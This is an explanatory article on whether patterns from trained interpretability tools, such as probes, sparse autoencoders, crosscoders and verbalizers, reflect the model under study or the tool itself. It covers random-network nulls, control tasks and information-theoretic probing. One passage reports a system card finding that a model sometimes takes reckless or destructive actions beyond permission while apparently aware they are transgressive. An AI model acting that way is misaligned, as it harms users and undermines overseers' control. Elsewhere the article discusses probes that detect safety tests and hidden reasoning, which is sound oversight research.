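# When trained interpretability tools show their own patterns instead of the model's

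## Background: trained tools and the question of where a pattern comes from

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. Engineers design how a network learns, but they do not choose what it learns, and the result is a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore use tools to find patterns in those numbers. Many of these tools are themselves neural networks, trained on data much as the network under study was. A pattern in a tool's output may reflect something in that network, or it may be something the tool would have produced anyway, and the two have proved hard to tell apart.

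### What a language model computes

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

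Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another table. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

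$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. The vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position is an activation. Activations are the raw material for nearly all the tools that follow.

The tables of numbers inside the layers are the model's parameters. They start random, and training adjusts them to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing its task. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Because training is guided only by the loss, it does not directly favor properties that the loss does not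 measure. Two runs from different random starts can also end with different parameters but about the same loss. Both points apply to trained interpretability tools as well as to the models they study.

### The tools in outline

A trained tool is an analysis method with parameters of its own, which researchers fit by optimisation while the model under study stays frozen.

The simplest trained tool is the probe. Researchers collect activations, label each one with a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activation. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model's later layers use it. Barez and colleagues treat this as the method's central weakness.

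A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rebuilds each activation by adding up a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and its classic loss is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, $z_j$ is how strongly entry $j$ is active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using entries at all. An entry is called a latent. Researchers look up the passages on which a latent is most active and name it after what those passages have in common. The attraction is that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas latents tend to look cleaner; Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of readable ones from a one-layer transformer.

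A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary, but to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Because it models a step of computation, while a sparse autoencoder only describes a state, researchers link its latents into diagrams of how a model got from a prompt to an answer. In a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, latents can write to their own layer and all later ones.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a single dictionary that covers several layers or two models at once. In the two-model case, each latent has one activation strength but a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction in one model has shrunk to zero, researchers take it to represent a concept that only the other model has.

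Routers come from mixture-of-experts layers, which are split into many sub-networks (experts). For each token, a trained router picks the few experts that process it. Some interpretability tools also contain a router, which decides which dictionary or layer should handle an input. Its choices can appear to sort inputs by kind.

A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two designs. An Activation Oracle answers questions about an activation, and it learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model writes a short description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

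### Where a pattern can come from

Each of these tools is trained by solving its own optimisation problem, and the model under study is one part of that problem. Researchers hope the patterns they see come from what the model learned in training, but patterns can also come from three other sources.

A pattern can come from the model's architecture. A transformer with random parameters has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different vectors and carries them forward along the residual stream. A pattern can also come from the input data. Many English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a classifier that can tell words apart can sort much of a text into nouns and verbs, whatever the model has done with the words.

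The remaining source is the tool itself. Its objective favours some solutions over others. The $\lambda$ term above penalises all activity, so a sparse autoencoder tends to underestimate a latent's strength, even when the latent is plainly present. The tool's capacity also matters, because a flexible enough probe can memorise its training examples. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which use random labels. The random starting point also affects the result. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's latents reappear when someone retrains it on the same data from a different start, although the frequent and clear-cut ones tend to reappear.

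The formatting of a verbalizer's descriptions can come from its training data rather than from the model under study. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing in their objective requires a description to be readable, or even related to the meaning of the activation. To get readable text, they first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. Those summaries had short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the verbalizer kept that style through all the later training. The headings in its descriptions therefore reflect the summaries and are not evidence that the model under study organizes its information by topic.

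A pattern like this is a tool artifact, meaning the tool's objective, capacity or random initialization would produce it even if the model lacked the claimed property. Researchers usually test for one by running a null, which repeats the whole analysis where that property is absent by design, such as on a model with random parameters or on data with random labels.

### The salmon and the random network

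The best-known null test in brain science used a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. Photographs appeared for ten seconds each, with twelve seconds of rest between them, and the team then looked for places where the signal differed between photographs and rest.

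The analysis software divides the scanned volume into small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one separately. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at a threshold of one in a thousand, several of them in a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. With that many tests, noise alone should produce about eight false alarms at this threshold, and smoothing the images, a routine step, makes noise clump together. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even after they relaxed the threshold to one in four.

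Every major software package for brain imaging already included these corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant papers from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had corrected, so about a quarter had not. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honors research that makes people laugh and then think. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the study changed how researchers think about correction.

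In December 2025 a position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, offered a counterpart for neural networks. In place of the dead fish, the researchers used BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its parameters set at random, so that it had learned nothing about language or films. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer they extracted the principal components, the directions along which the averaged activations vary most, and tested whether each component correlated with the sentiment label. Several did, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

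The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, as the salmon team had done. With a threshold of one in twenty, about one component in twenty should pass by luck. They say this is the easy case, because correcting for the number of tests fixes it. They worry more about an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give.

They found one with the same film reviews, this time training probes on 1,000 sentences at every layer of the ordinary, fully trained BERT and of 100 copies with fresh random parameters. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin. Probing studies would usually count this as a positive result, and it would have survived correction for multiple tests. Yet no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the gap widened towards the later layers. The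 likely reason is that random layers keep "wonderful" and "dreadful" apart, and the probe itself can learn which word goes with a good review.

In a similar test on parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies, but by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against reading this as proof that the other layers lack the information. They have it, but much of it was already in the words, and only the trained model's lead over the random one can be attributed to training.

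### What rests on the answer

False interpretability findings can do harm, because such findings now inform decisions about whether to release a model and explanations of what went wrong after an incident. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He adds that the written reasoning of recent models is becoming a poorer guide to this, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

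Some of the resulting claims are strong. Anthropic reports in the Claude Mythos 5 system card that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. That may well be right, but if a text describes someone deleting files without permission, a tool could pick up the idea of transgression from the words alone. Evidence that the model is aware has to go beyond what a tool could infer from the text.

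Evidence from outside the tool can settle such doubts. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations. These repeatedly presented the user as really being a native speaker of the other language, which led the researchers to check the training data. There they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Anyone could inspect these faulty data without having to trust the verbalizer.

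Claims about what fine-tuning changes are exposed in the same way. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a raw "base" model into, say, a chat assistant, and crosscoders had seemed to reveal concepts that it creates from nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of this to the loss. The standard crosscoder pays a penalty for each latent equal to

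$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right),$$

where $f_j$ is the latent's activation and the two $d_j$ are its directions in the base model and the chat model. Suppose a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Keeping a base direction for it costs something and improves the reconstruction only a little, so the cheapest solution can be to set that direction to zero. The latent then looks exactly like a concept that only the chat model has. A related error arises when the base model's share of the concept ends up spread over other latents.

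To see how often this happens, Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent could account for the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 such latents showed one error or the other. The crosscoder's neat separation of latents into three groups (base only, shared, chat only) was an artifact of the loss. The team then trained a second crosscoder that drops the penalty and instead keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text. This nearly eliminated the errors and left a set of chat-specific latents, including some for false information and several kinds of refusal.

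## Testing a probe with control tasks

A part-of-speech probe takes in the activation $h$ that a model computes for one word and puts out a probability for each possible tag (noun, verb, adjective and so on). The simplest version is linear:

$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ give each tag a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An MLP probe adds one or two hidden layers between $h$ and the scores, for example $\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The researcher trains the probe to give high probability to the tags that human annotators chose, then tests it on new sentences.

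Suppose the probe gets 97% of the tags right. The model under study may have computed each word's part of speech from the sentence and stored it in the activation. This would require using the neighbouring words, since "love" is a noun in "love is blind" but often a verb elsewhere. Alternatively, the probe may only identify each word and give the usual tag it learned for that word. Testing on new sentences does not distinguish these explanations, because the probe has already seen most of the words in training.

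### One random label per word type

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how far the duller route could take a probe. Their control task keeps the sentences, the activations and the probe design, and changes only the labels:

1. List every word type in the corpus. A word type is a distinct word, such as "house", however often it occurs.
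2. Draw one random tag $C(v)$ for each word type $v$, independently of the others and with roughly the frequencies of the real tags.
3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word carries its type's random tag. "House" might now be an adverb in every sentence.
4. Train a fresh copy of the probe on these labels and score it on held-out sentences.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and recall the tag that goes with it. Selectivity is the gap between the scores:

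$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

In an invented example, there are ten equally common tags and a test set of 1,000 words, 960 of which also occurred in training. On the control task, a perfect memoriser would get those 960 right and correctly guess about 4 of the other 40, so the ceiling is about 96.4%. Probes A and B both score 95% on the real tags, but on the control task A scores 55% and B scores 94%, giving them selectivities of 40 and 1 percentage points. Probe B is close to the ceiling, so it could have scored 95% on the real tags using little more than a look-up table of words, though this doesn't prove that it did. Probe A cannot hold such a table, so its 95% must depend partly on how the activations are arranged, with words of the same tag near each other.

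High selectivity rules out rote learning of arbitrary labels, but little else. Ordinary word vectors already group nouns with nouns to some degree, so a selective probe can do well without using context.

### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word embeddings and two more layers that add context. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-annotated grammar and 45 part-of-speech tags.

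They also tried a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They used these rules rather than random word positions because sentences differ in length. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by multiplying their activations through a single matrix.

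With default settings, the probes on ELMo's first context layer gave these results, in per cent and percentage points:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
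| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For parts of speech, the simpler probe is clearly the better choice. The MLPs are only a tenth of a point more accurate and can memorise almost the whole vocabulary, so their high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The choice is less clear for dependencies, where the MLPs are three to five points more accurate. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and they accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for that reason and then try to make it more selective.

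Two ways of restraining a probe had mixed effects on its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular method, sets random entries to zero during training. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered selectivity for both part-of-speech MLPs (from 4.2 to 3.4 for the larger one) but raised it from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear probe. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech and helped somewhat for dependencies. A likely reason is that researchers use these methods to stop a probe from doing well in training but badly on test data. Memorising words does not cause that problem, because what the probe memorises is just as useful in the test.

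Shrinking the probe worked better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the part-of-speech MLP still had 97.2% accuracy, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also helped at the right strength, which was hard to guess in advance. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences improved selectivity for parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies.

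### What selectivity does to a comparison of layers

Several earlier studies found that probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first context layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small gap with a linear probe, 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Their alternative explanation for the first layer's higher accuracy is that it is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag.

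They also tested an untrained version of the context layers, running on ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe scored 96.3% on it, nearly as high as on the second trained layer. But selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained version, so its probe had much easier access to word identity. The second trained layer made words harder to identify and still supported nearly the same accuracy. This is decent evidence that the layer had learned something about parts of speech, although accuracy alone would suggest it had learned almost nothing.

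Selectivity can rise from the first layer to the second simply because words have become harder to recognise, even if information about grammar stays constant or shrinks a little. Higher selectivity is therefore not evidence that the second layer is better. Hewitt and Liang left the question open, and answering it took another method.

### When labels are shuffled example by example

The control task depends on each word keeping its random label from training to test. Some researchers instead shuffle the labels example by example, so that "house" is a noun in one sentence and an adverb in the next. A large probe can still memorise its training examples, but this does not help it label new ones, so control accuracy falls to chance whatever the probe's capacity. In the invented example above, probes A and B would both score about 10% on such a control. Selectivity would then be just accuracy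 minus chance, which is 85 for both probes, and could not be used to tell them apart.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a small MLP to predict from the representations of two country names whether the countries share a border. As a control, they permuted the labels at random, citing Hewitt and Liang. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six language models, as they expected for a two-way choice, so the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 add no information beyond the accuracies. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give each country a random property and derive the border labels from it. The probe would then be able to use what it memorised about France in one pair on other pairs that include France.

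Recent work has the same problem. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, assigned each multiple-choice question a fixed random answer letter. Fixing the letter does not help if each question appears only once, because cross-validation tests the probe on questions that were not in its training set. The study still treats selectivity above 25 points as a sign that probe capacity does not explain the result. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a shuffled-label control on a three-class task for thirteen language models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Probe accuracy was within a percentage point of one third for every model. This result shows that test examples have not leaked into training and confirms the chance level, but a probe with an enormous capacity to memorise would also have passed.

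Loose descriptions of the method may be partly to blame. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines a control task as one that assigns random labels "to inputs", which fits either version. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) applied the method correctly in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. They gave each word one of 17 arbitrary labels and trained an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The probe scored 96% on real parts of speech and 63% on the control, so the control did measure the probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels.

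Outside word-level tasks, the researcher has to identify what a probe could memorise in training that recurs in the test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the reasoning than with states from late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between states and labels. This control shuffles labels by example, but it is sound because the control probe can still reach the accuracy that position alone allows.

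Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences, which seldom recur. For properties of sentences, he points to control datasets, where every example used to train the original model has the same value of the property, so the model has no reason to learn it. Probes could sometimes still predict the property.

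### Control accuracy depends on the model as well

Hewitt and Liang's argument treats success on the control task as the probe's own work. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with all its parameters reset at random. Besides the usual probes they used one of their own design, which has no separate classifier. It trains a string of 200 vectors, placed in front of the text, that gets GPT-2 itself to produce the tag. Accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

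| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three probes on the trained model, but it learns almost nothing on the random model, as a good probe should. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed about the same when the model changed. Instead, it fell for every probe, and it fell sharply for prompting.

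In ELMo, by contrast, the untrained network made memorising easier, which makes a simple correction harder to find. The linear probe's control accuracy (its accuracy minus its selectivity) was 75.7% on the untrained context layers and 71.2% on the first trained one. The results may differ because the untrained ELMo kept its trained word embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything in GPT-2.

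Selectivity is a property of a probe and a representation together. It is most useful for choosing between similar probes on the same activations, such as an MLP with 10 hidden units and one with 1,000. Differences in selectivity between layers or models can reflect both how easily a probe can find grammatical information and how easily it can identify words. Comparing very different probes is also risky, since prompting uses the capacity of the model being studied.

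### The objection from information theory

A more basic objection came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They hold that a probe should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once $R$ is known. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper limit on it through its average loss on test data, $H_q(T \mid R)$. Hence

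$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, and "the representation encodes it" versus "the probe learned it" is a false choice. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

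They then argue against probing itself. Two different sentences will practically never give BERT the same activations, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its activations. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and if the process is reversible, it cannot remove any. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure that amount, which is a fact about English and not about BERT. Hewitt and Liang had already conceded that if a representation loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

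In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which alter the representation and leave the labels alone. The function $c$ strips out context, leaving a fixed vector for each word type, and the gain is

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

For part of speech, the estimated gains over fastText, a standard set of word vectors, were positive in only five of eleven languages and slightly negative in the other six. They never exceeded 9% of the total uncertainty. Negative gains are impossible in theory, since $c(R)$ contains nothing that $R$ lacks, but they arise in practice because probes have limited training data and some representations are harder to learn from than others. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a proper definition of ease of extraction, but they did not attempt one.

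Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to defend the original distinction. They split a probe's loss into three terms:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. Because this term is never negative, a low loss always requires high mutual information, no matter how well the probe has learned the task. The formula therefore doesn't support Zhu and Rudzicz's argument that a low loss can come either from high mutual information or from a probe that has learned the task well.

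Zhu and Rudzicz's other claim, that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, has had more influence, and Belinkov repeats it in his review. The claim looks doubtful. The proof assumes that control labels are independent of the representation, but a control task gives each word type a fixed label. If the word can be identified from the activation, the label is not independent of the activation, and the control task relies on this dependence. In tests on three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it was similar to the correlation between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion, but those correlations were low too.

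### Information that a given probe can use

The better answer drops the assumption that probing is about mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information places no limit on the work needed to extract it. Only the plain text is any use to a reader without the key. They therefore measure the information available to a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, for instance all linear ones:

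$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right].$$

The second expression is the loss of the best probe in the family. Under this definition, processing can add usable information, as decryption does, so it makes sense to ask what BERT has contributed. However, every result is relative to the family of probes. A linear probe can support the claim that part of speech is linearly readable at this layer, but the claim that the layer "contains" part of speech is too imprecise to test.

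Hewitt and colleagues used this to separate what context adds from what the word alone gives away. They train one probe on the word embedding $B$ joined to the activation $R$, and another on the embedding joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract:

$$\text{Perf}([B;R]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]).$$

Both probes receive the word's embedding, so the comparison measures only what the activation adds. With the usual subtraction of a separate baseline, ELMo's first context layer scored 0.20 bits on a coarse set of tags and the second scored 0.16. When both probes received the embedding, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20. Hewitt and Liang were right that access to word identity had exaggerated the gap, but the first layer still scored higher. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the embedding does not supply lasted into much deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested.

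One of the original objectors also changed the framework. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. Under this definition, too, processing the input can increase this amount. But when examples are very scarce, BERT's long vectors do worse than ignoring the input and using the overall frequencies of the tags, because the learner overfits. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough learner, the result converges on the mutual information used in the 2020 paper, so the disagreement was largely about a limit that no actual probe reaches.

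### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already built the amount of data into their measure. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In their online code, she sends a first small block of $n_1$ labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $D_1, \dots, D_S$, the total is

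$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in D_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $q_{s-1}$ is the probe that they have trained on all the blocks before $D_s$. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the code is short. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words improves slowly, and Alice pays for every mistake on the way.

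An alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe's parameters directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \rho}\left[\, \sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid x_j)} \right].$$

The first term is the description length of the probe, measured as the distance between the fitted distribution $\rho$ over its parameters $w$ and a distribution $\pi$ agreed in advance. The second is the description length of the labels given the probe.

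Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's embedding layer it scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control, so selectivity was negative. The MLP could learn the random tags, but the online code needed 302 kilobits for them, compared with 173 for the real tags. The control task had the higher accuracy in eight of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, while the real task had the shorter description length in all ten. Description length also ranked ELMo's first context layer above the second, at 96 kilobits against 115, in agreement with conditional probing. The ranking of these layers by accuracy could reverse from one random seed to another.

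Description length thus removes much of the need to tune a probe for selectivity. The result still depends on the probe's design and the size of the dataset, and there is no length below which a representation "has" a property, so lengths are meaningful only when compared with each other. A short code also does not prove that the model learned the property. In another part-of-speech experiment, the online code was 462 kilobits long using ELMo's embeddings alone, 294 using a first context layer with random weights, and 192 using the trained layer. Much of the reduction required no training of the context layers, so a random-model null is still necessary. The same kind of null has become a standard challenge to sparse autoencoders.

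These measures show what a probe can extract, but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov describes conflicting evidence about use. In one study, researchers used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at subject-verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes had found easily did not necessarily make the model's predictions much worse. Li and colleagues removed the attention heads that GPT-2 needed for each of five properties and measured the damage to its next-word predictions. Part of speech had the highest probing accuracy of the five, but removing the heads for named entities and for coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) did more harm. This ranking is rough because removing a head also removes whatever else it carries. Belinkov advises using probes for relative claims about how extractable a property is, and intervening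 on the model before making any claim about use.

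## Ruling out the prompt and the dataset when probing current models

Part-of-speech probes label single words, so they can memorise the labels of words that recur in the test set. Most probes on current models label whole prompts. They predict whether a request comes from a safety test, whether the model will refuse it, or whether the model saw the text in training. A prompt seldom occurs twice, so memorising training labels doesn't help a probe on held-out prompts. Researchers also tend to use simple linear probes, but even these can overfit. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 entries, enough for a linear probe to fit any labelling of 100 prompts perfectly. Scoring each prompt with a probe that did not train on it prevents this overfitting from inflating the results.

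It does not control for anything else that the examples in a class have in common. If all the safety tests are multiple-choice questions and all the ordinary requests ask for help with an email, a probe can separate the two by format, and it will do equally well on held-out prompts. This is easy in large models, because their activations carry format, length, topic and much else in a form that a linear probe can use. For example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a linear probe predicts human-rated question difficulty about as well as an MLP does.

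Shuffling the labels does not expose the problem, because it breaks the label's link to the format as well as its link to the claimed property. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) therefore uses each of its controls to test one rival explanation. For example, a probe on counts of the prompt's tokens tests whether the words alone are enough to predict the label, and a probe on random numbers in place of activations tests for overfitting.

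### The same probe on another model

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used a second model to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the prompts. It gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 100 requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. A panel of language models classified 58 of the responses as answers and 42 as clarifying questions. A linear probe then predicted which kind of response Llama would give from the activation at the prompt's last token, before Llama had written anything. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5) was 0.63 at the first layer and peaked at 0.866 deep in the network. From layer 16 on, the probe scored higher than all 200 repetitions with shuffled labels.

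An identical probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had produced none of the responses, reached 0.72, so about three fifths of the first probe's advantage over guessing was available without the 70B model. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that ambiguous requests invite clarifying questions and that any competent model represents ambiguity.

The remaining 14 points may not all reflect Llama's own decision. A larger model can represent the same prompt in more detail, as Jalal-Kamali concedes. The 0.866 score comes from the best of twenty layers, and with only 100 prompts its standard error is around four points. A stricter control would use another large model that treats the same requests differently, such as DeepSeek-R1, which complied fully with 95 of them.

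### Position and difficulty

When a probe takes many activations from one text, it can predict the label from their positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore includes two position controls for its probes, which predict whether patching in a reasoning state will succeed. The study scores the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. It also keeps all states from one question together in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring states are nearly alike.

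The probes averaged 0.836 over 25 reasoning tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. The origin control, which gives each position a random label, scored 0.615, so a probe can partly identify where a state comes from. The within-position control, which shuffles the real labels at each position, scored only 0.552. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the three figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. Position therefore explains little of the result, except on a task about judging causes, where Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

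Neither control rules out question difficulty as an explanation for the probe's accuracy. Some questions have many successful states and others have few, and shuffling labels across questions removes this difference too. So a probe that detects easy questions would beat the within-position control even if it could not distinguish between states within the same chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels within each question would test whether it can.

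### Surface differences between two sets of text

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) examines probes for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions during training. Such a probe learns to separate suspect texts from texts the model is unlikely to have seen, and it will use any difference between the two sets. Braun therefore first measures how well a classifier can separate them without using anything the model under study has computed. This baseline uses averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

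On WikiMIA, a common test set for this purpose, the baseline reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.855. WikiMIA separates seen from unseen texts by date, so the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary. A probe's success on WikiMIA is therefore not evidence of memorisation. Braun also compared training and validation texts from the Pile, the corpus used to train the small Pythia language models. The baseline scored 0.49 to 0.52 on these texts, about chance, and the probes showed no sign of memorisation in any of four runs.

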